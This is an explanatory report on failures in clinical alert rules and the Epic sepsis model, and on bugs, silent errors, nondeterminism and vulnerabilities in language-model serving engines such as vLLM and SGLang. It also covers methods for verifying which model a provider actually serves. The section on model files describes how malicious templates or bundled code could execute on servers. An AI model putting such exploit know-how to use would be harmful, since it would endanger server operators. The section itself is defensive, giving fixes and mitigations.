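One alert was meant to appear for smokers who were not taking any drug to help them quit. It relied on a list of drugs defined by ingredient, including varenicline, which was then sold only as tablets. In 2021, American regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the hospital's drug database added the spray, the list automatically included it. Smokers who used the spray for their eyes were then counted as already being treated, so the alert stopped appearing for them. One of the researchers noticed the problem after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the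 spray. An automatic update caused this failure, whereas the amiodarone rule failed because its code did not update automatically.

At several organisations, eye drops for glaucoma similarly suppressed a reminder to give heart patients a beta-blocker, because the drops contain a drug of that class. Ignoring how a drug is taken can also cause false alerts. Cyclosporine requires blood monitoring when transplant patients swallow it, but not when people use it as eye drops. Doctors dismissing the needless reminder wrote comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!" Such comments exposed three of the nine failures, all false alerts.

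Rules that always take the route of administration into account can also fail. One hospital suppressed warnings about duplicate drugs whenever their routes differed. This made sense for a shampoo and a tablet, but it also hid cases where a patient was getting both an oral and an injected blood thinner.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large vendor of patient-record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Researchers often judge such a model by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

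Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In a 2021 study, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 admissions and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model caught only a third of sepsis cases. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined this result with those of two later studies and obtained an AUROC of 0.65. Two of Epic's other models also did worse in outside tests than Epic had reported, but its model for predicting patients' deterioration did about as well as reported.

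One weakness of the sepsis model was its use of antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert after that point adds little. Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it was better at every site. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

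Even the new version raises many false alarms. At Michigan, about 41 in every 1,000 patients in the analysis developed sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of them, the model flags about 25 of the 41. It also flags 17% of the other 959, or about 163 people, so only 13% of the patients it flags have sepsis. The right threshold depends on the hospital. On the model's scale of 0 to 100, catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's setting.

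These figures exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, when scores are unreliable if no blood count is available. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The test oracle is also imperfect, because a case counted as sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could therefore be scored as correct because it had prompted those orders. Recorded sepsis rates did not rise after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small, but untreated sepsis still went uncounted. The study also did not test whether the alerts save lives.

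### Rules and a learned model in one checker

A hospital can combine rules with a learned model. In *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to check blood-thinner prescriptions in South Korea. It has 44 rules about the patient, 1,129 rules about drug interactions, and a model trained on 75,200 prescriptions from one hospital to predict which ones make pharmacists intervene. Either the rules or the model can raise an alert.

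At least two pharmacists then reviewed every prescription from a few chosen days:

| Hospital | Prescriptions | Prescriptions with alerts | Needed intervention | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, where the team built the checker | 466 | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| B, outside hospital | 966 | 310 | 82 | 0 |
| C, outside hospital, first test | 417 | 117 | 22 | 0 |
| C, second test | 31 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

At hospital B, the checker flagged about a third of all prescriptions, including all 82 that needed intervention. Flagging a random third would have missed about 56 of those 82, so the result is good evidence that the checker works there. By the formula for clean test runs, the result is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 3.6%. The checker also raised 228 alerts that led to no intervention.

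Data problems affected both the rules and the learned model. In pilot tests at hospital A, some rules used outdated laboratory results or miscalculated how long treatment had lasted. The team revised nine rules and added six. The learned model contributed to 39% of alerts at hospital B, compared with 26% at hospital A. Jeong and colleagues attribute the difference to missing laboratory results.

The model may also have learned to accept some kinds of errors because pharmacists had missed them in the training prescriptions. Routine review had marked 1.1% of those prescriptions as errors, but when pharmacists at the same hospital checked every prescription in a 2024 sample, they found errors in 2.6%. That sample contained only 12 errors, so the true difference is uncertain.

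### What monitoring can catch

The rules in these cases mostly failed after a specific change to a code, setting, list or software. A learned model can fail in the same ways, but it can also become less accurate because patients or medical practice differ from those in its training data, even if every code is correct. The two types of failure need different monitoring.

Counting alerts takes little effort and works well for sudden changes, such as the lead alert stopping, but poorly for a slow decline like that of the amiodarone alert. A change in the count also does not show whether the rule or the hospital has changed. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, looked for trends in about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic. The count for one alert, which warns that an infected patient is not properly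 isolated, rose sharply in April 2023. Specialists found no error in its logic and no recent edit, but the clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks.

For rules, rerunning test patients after every update is a stronger check, because a single invented patient can show that an alert has stopped working. Test patients newly prescribed amiodarone exposed that fault as soon as someone tried them. Hospitals can also count the errors that a rule is meant to prevent. Prictor (2022), in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, cites a Korean hospital where researchers found nine orders above the maximum dose for high-risk drugs, even though the hospital had a system meant to stop them. Staff found and corrected an error in the program, and no more such orders appeared.

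Testing a learned model on a few invented patients reveals little about its accuracy, which is a rate measured over many patients. One radiology group, described in *State of the AI* (2026), checks every day that its models are running and every week for changes in their use, failures and input data. Its charts flag values outside limits set from earlier counts. Such charts could catch a sudden loss of laboratory results, but they could not show that a model had never suited the hospital, because they compare it only with its own past. A hospital has to compare the model's predictions with its own patients' outcomes to find that out, as Michigan did.

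### What the records leave out

When Wright and colleagues searched for earlier reports of failures like those in Boston, they found only two, both over 20 years old. Yet nearly everyone in their survey had experienced a malfunction, so published cases must be a small fraction of the total. The exact fraction is unknown because hospitals cannot count silent failures they have not found. The four malfunctions in a system with 201 alerts do not give a failure rate either, since a slow decline is easy to miss on a graph. The nine route failures came from a collection chosen for that theme, so they do not show how common such failures are compared with other kinds.

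The Boston figures count alerts rather than patients, and one patient can trigger the same alert many times. They also do not show how many patients were harmed. Co and colleagues did not link hospitals' scores to patient outcomes, but they cite an earlier study in which preventable harm from drugs fell by 43% for every 5% increase in the Leapfrog score. At that rate, closing the 28-point gap between the average hospital in 2018 and the product as designed would prevent about 96% of such harm. That estimate is hard to believe, and hospitals with high scores probably differ from the others in more than their alerts.

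## Bug and vulnerability records of language model serving engines

vLLM, SGLang and other open-source serving engines have public bug trackers. A fault in one of these engines can degrade a model's answers even when nothing is wrong with the model's weights.

### From request to answer

When a serving engine starts, it loads the model's weights into the memory of its processors, usually GPUs. It then handles each request as follows:

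1. It splits the text into tokens.
2. It runs these tokens through the model's layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information about a token with information about earlier ones.
3. It keeps some of the results in a cache, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token.
4. The model produces a score for every possible next token, and the engine picks one. This step is called sampling. The engine can always take the highest score, or choose at random in a way that favours high scores.
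5. It adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

To keep the GPUs busy, the engine processes many users' requests together in a batch. Requests join and leave the batch all the time.

Batching can change an answer even without a bug, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them in order, each step gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, so the total is 100. If it adds them in pairs, the first pair rounds to 100 and the second gives 0.8, so the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoRun* that a GPU may switch between these two orders depending on the batch size. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

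The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the engine picks, and everything after that token may then differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes asking a large Qwen model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", always taking the highest-scoring token. No part of the system was faulty, but the runs produced 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are correct.

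### 929 bugs in five engines

*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 929 bugs in llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. The researchers drew a random sample for each engine from nearly 2,500 closed reports that the projects had labelled as bugs by December 2024, then removed feature requests, user errors and reports with too little detail.

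Two researchers developed categories from half of the bugs and then classified the other half separately. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.93 for symptoms and 0.87 for causes. A few bugs had more than one symptom:

| Symptom | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The engine crashes | 603 |
| The output is wrong or unexpected | 122 |
| One feature fails while the rest works | 107 |
| The engine is unusually slow or uses too much memory | 53 |
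| The engine stops responding | 35 |
| Something goes wrong inside with no visible sign | 12 |

The researchers found 28 root causes and sorted them into five groups. Mistakes in the engine's own functions made up 41%, problems with particular hardware or other software 29%, and problems with settings 23%. Problems with handling text and problems with managing memory and other resources made up about 4% each. The most common root cause was an incorrectly implemented algorithm, with 184 cases.

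These figures cover only reported bugs and don't measure how often engines fail. People are less likely to notice and report an invisible fault than a crash, so the last row of the table is probably far too low.

Wrong output is also hard to recognise, because most questions have many acceptable answers. Liu and colleagues therefore looked at what had made people suspicious in 102 cases of bad text. The text contained garbled characters in 37 cases and made no sense in 20. In 17, the output differed between engines or settings even with randomness switched off. The answer was far too long or too short in 15 cases and repetitive in 13.

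The researchers then used these signs, along with crashes, to test llama.cpp and found two bugs that its developers confirmed and fixed. But none of the signs would reveal an error in a single answer that is fluent and looks sensible. Differences between runs can also be false alarms, as the Feynman answers show.

### Three months to find one setting

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, studied faults that make answers worse without any error message, all of which they call "silent errors". They found 90 in the public records of vLLM and SGLang and analysed the 70 that developers had closed. Liu and colleagues use the term more narrowly and would class many of these faults as unexpected output.

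The most common symptom, at 44%, was normal-looking text that scored worse on benchmarks. About 31% of the causes were in the engine's general code, 26% in its implementation of a particular model, and 25% in the low-level routines that run on the GPU. The other 19% were rounding problems with no logical mistake.

One of these errors affected Google's Gemma 3 model in vLLM. Five of every six layers in Gemma 3 use sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent part of the text. The remaining layers should cover all of it, but vLLM applied the window to them too. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning, fell by nearly 30%.

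In one example, the model was asked for the total cost of a food order with a 20% delivery fee and a $5 tip. A reference implementation gave the correct total of $29. With vLLM, the model correctly priced the sandwiches at $15, the chips at $3 and the cookies at $2, but added them as 15 + 15 + 15 and gave a total of $100. The error looks like an arithmetic mistake by the model, and according to Gu and colleagues, developers took three months to trace it to the attention setting.

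Their tool, Ekka, automates the search by comparing the engine with a trusted implementation of the same model, often the one in Hugging Face's Transformers library. It runs both on the same prompt and records each component's output. AI agents then match the corresponding components and write code that puts their outputs into the same format. Matching is difficult because vLLM may merge three components into one. This is a form of differential testing, but it compares intermediate results as well as the final output.

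The two sets of numbers never match exactly, because of rounding. Ekka therefore also runs the reference implementation at higher precision, treats the result as exact, and calculates

error ratio = (engine's distance from exact) / (reference's distance from exact)

Suppose the exact value is 1.000 and the ordinary reference gives 1.002. If an engine gives 1.0022, the ratio of its error to the reference's error is 1.1, which is normal rounding. If it gives 1.020, the ratio is 10. In tests, 99% of correct components had ratios below about 1.4, while faulty ones had ratios from 3 to over 1,000. A fault corrupts everything calculated after it, so Ekka looks for the first component from which the ratio stays high.

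On 17 known bugs, Ekka listed three possibly faulty components per attempt. The list included the faulty component in 80% of single attempts, and in at least one of five attempts for 88% of the bugs. Each diagnosis cost about $30. Over one month, Ekka also diagnosed four open errors, and the developers confirmed all four.

The 17 bugs include only those the researchers could reproduce. They left out 24 others in the same parts of the software, many because the model was too large or required hardware they lacked. Ekka is also poorly suited to timing faults and needs a correct reference. Its main limitation is that it only diagnoses problems somebody has already noticed.

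### Three faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, blames three overlapping faults in its serving systems:

| Fault | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour | Corrected routing, from 4 September |
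| From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers made very unlikely tokens look likely | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code, from three models | Setting reversed on 2 September |
| In late August, new sampling code triggered a compiler bug that could discard the most likely token | Worse answers from Haiku 3.5, and possibly from two other models | New code withdrawn, from 4 September |

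The first fault became much worse on 29 August, when a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some had many messages misrouted, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

Removing an earlier workaround exposed the third fault. In December 2024, engineers found that the most likely token sometimes disappeared because parts of the calculation used different levels of precision and ranked different tokens first, so they added a workaround. In August they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. This bug gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could come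 and go depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, and had tried changes on small groups of users first. It says these checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer may still be right. The evaluations were also noisy, and each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

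The first fault would have been hard to detect in any case because it affected so few requests. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and all of them fail, a benchmark score falls by at most 0.8 percentage points. That is well within the usual margin of error for a 1,000-question benchmark with a score of about 80%, which is 2.5 points either way.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve customers. It added tests for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which is slightly slower. It also planned better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. The postmortem doesn't report how many of the three faults the new evaluations would have caught.

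### Model files that can run code

A downloaded model may include program code as well as weights, and it often includes a template for arranging a conversation as text. If the engine runs the code or template without restrictions, whoever made the model can take control of the server, even though swapping one model for another should change only the system's knowledge.

vLLM has a setting that lets users refuse to run code supplied with a model. The US government's vulnerability database, NVD, records in CVE-2026-27893 that versions from 0.10.1 up to, but not including, 0.18.0 could ignore that refusal. Two files in vLLM had the permission permanently switched on. NVD lists another vLLM flaw in which a security check on model loading disappeared if Python was running in its optimised mode. The developers had written the check as an assertion, a type of test that Python skips in that mode.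 They fixed this in version 0.22.0.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), the official record, describes a flaw in SGLang that could let a malicious template in a model file run code on the server. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities, explains that SGLang processed the template without a sandbox, a restricted environment that would have prevented this. The Hacker News gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and lists two earlier flaws of the same kind, one in a package for llama.cpp in 2024 and one in vLLM in 2025.

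In all these cases, the engine treated some part of a model file as harmless data. Ordinary tests would not reveal the mistake, because benign model files behave as expected.

CERT/CC recommends processing templates in a sandbox. SGLang's maintainers did not respond while CERT/CC was coordinating the report, but Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected, which suggests a fix followed. Upgrading to version 0.22.0 or later fixes the two vLLM flaws. Organisations can also limit the damage from undiscovered flaws by downloading models only from publishers they trust, keeping the engine off public networks, and giving it as little access as possible.

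### The price of identical answers

An engine can give the same answer to a prompt every time if it always adds numbers in the same order. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations to do this, all 1,000 answers to a prompt about Richard Feynman were identical. On a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of this method, compared with 26 seconds normally.

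The slowdown can be much larger. Zhao and colleagues found that this approach reduced how much text an engine could produce by up to 74%. With 32 requests in a batch, generating the next token for each took 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that adding one request that needed reproducible output slowed the whole batch by 56%.

Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, keeps the fast operations and fixes the batch size instead. It processes each prompt on its own, then generates answers in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy entries. This cut the time per step to 32.6 milliseconds. CoRun suits large jobs better than quiet periods, when most of the batch would be padding.

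In their test of CoRun, 32 prompts gave identical results alone and in a batch, on each of three models. But the answers were at most eight tokens long, which may be too short to reveal a difference, since the Feynman answers matched for 102 tokens before they diverged. The stronger evidence is a proof that CoRun's output does not depend on the other requests in the batch. The proof assumes the same hardware and software throughout, and relies on earlier checks that each GPU operation gives the same result at any position in a batch of fixed size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method that also keeps the order of addition the same on different GPU models.

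Reproducible output makes faults easier to find, because any difference between two runs is then worth investigating, but it does not make the output correct. For example, a reproducible engine with the Gemma fault would output the same incorrect $100 charge for the food order on every run.

### Checking which model a provider ran

Many users never see the engine that handles their requests and trust the company running it to use the model it advertises. The company could save money by substituting a smaller model or by quantising the advertised one, which means storing its numbers with fewer digits.

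*One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 were statistically incompatible with the official weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes an unofficial reseller that charged full price for GPT-5 but returned answers that matched GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model. An engine bug could also cause a mismatch, so a mismatch alone does not prove fraud. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a provider's ordinary operations can also change what runs under a model's name.

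A customer who has the official weights can run the model independently and compare many of its answers with the provider's. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that one such test, using an average of only ten samples per prompt, had a median power of 77.4%, so it would typically miss a real change about a quarter of the time. For a closed model, the customer can only compare the service's current answers with its past ones. Detection can also depend on the model's size. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a simple text classifier almost perfectly distinguished quantised from original versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but did no better than chance on the 8-billion-parameter version.

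A checker can run a much more precise test if the provider cooperates. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses the way engines often sample, which is to add a random number to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total. Suppose "yes" scores 2.0 and "no" scores 1.5, and the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the engine picks "no". If the provider shares the seed that generates the random numbers, a checker with the same weights can repeat the calculation and should also get "no". If the provider's answer has "yes" instead, the gap between the two totals is 0.3. Rounding occasionally causes a small gap, but a different model causes more and larger gaps.

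In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method detected four-bit quantisation almost perfectly within 300 tokens, at no extra cost to the provider. Subtler changes, such as compressing the cache, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the honest runs came from different types of GPU, the standard score could not reliably detect the smallest changes on one of the three models.

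Providers can also send compressed records of the model's internal values, which reveal four-bit quantisation after two tokens. However, these records do not show that the model generated the text, because a dishonest provider could write any text and then run the right model over it to produce matching records.

Both methods require the checker to have the model's weights, which companies with closed models will not give to customers. Zero-knowledge proofs would keep the weights secret, but they have required a very large amount of computation. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that one system would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 23 days of preparation.

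Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, reduces the cost by proving only a random sample of the steps. The provider first publishes a commitment, a sealed record that fixes the model without revealing it. If half of the work is wrong, each random check has a one in two chance of missing the problem, so 105 independent checks all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts to cheat then has at most a

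2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹

chance of ever succeeding, or about one in two trillion. Song applies this to three groups of checks, which makes 315 in total.

A less demanding version with 153 checks took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. An ordinary processor verified the proof in about 10 milliseconds. Song has not yet finished proving that this faster version keeps the model secret.

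The default settings also allow a provider to pass after skipping just under half of the computation or substituting just under half of the tokens. Lowering that limit to 10% requires 2,073 checks instead of 315 and makes each proof take about 6.6 times as much work.
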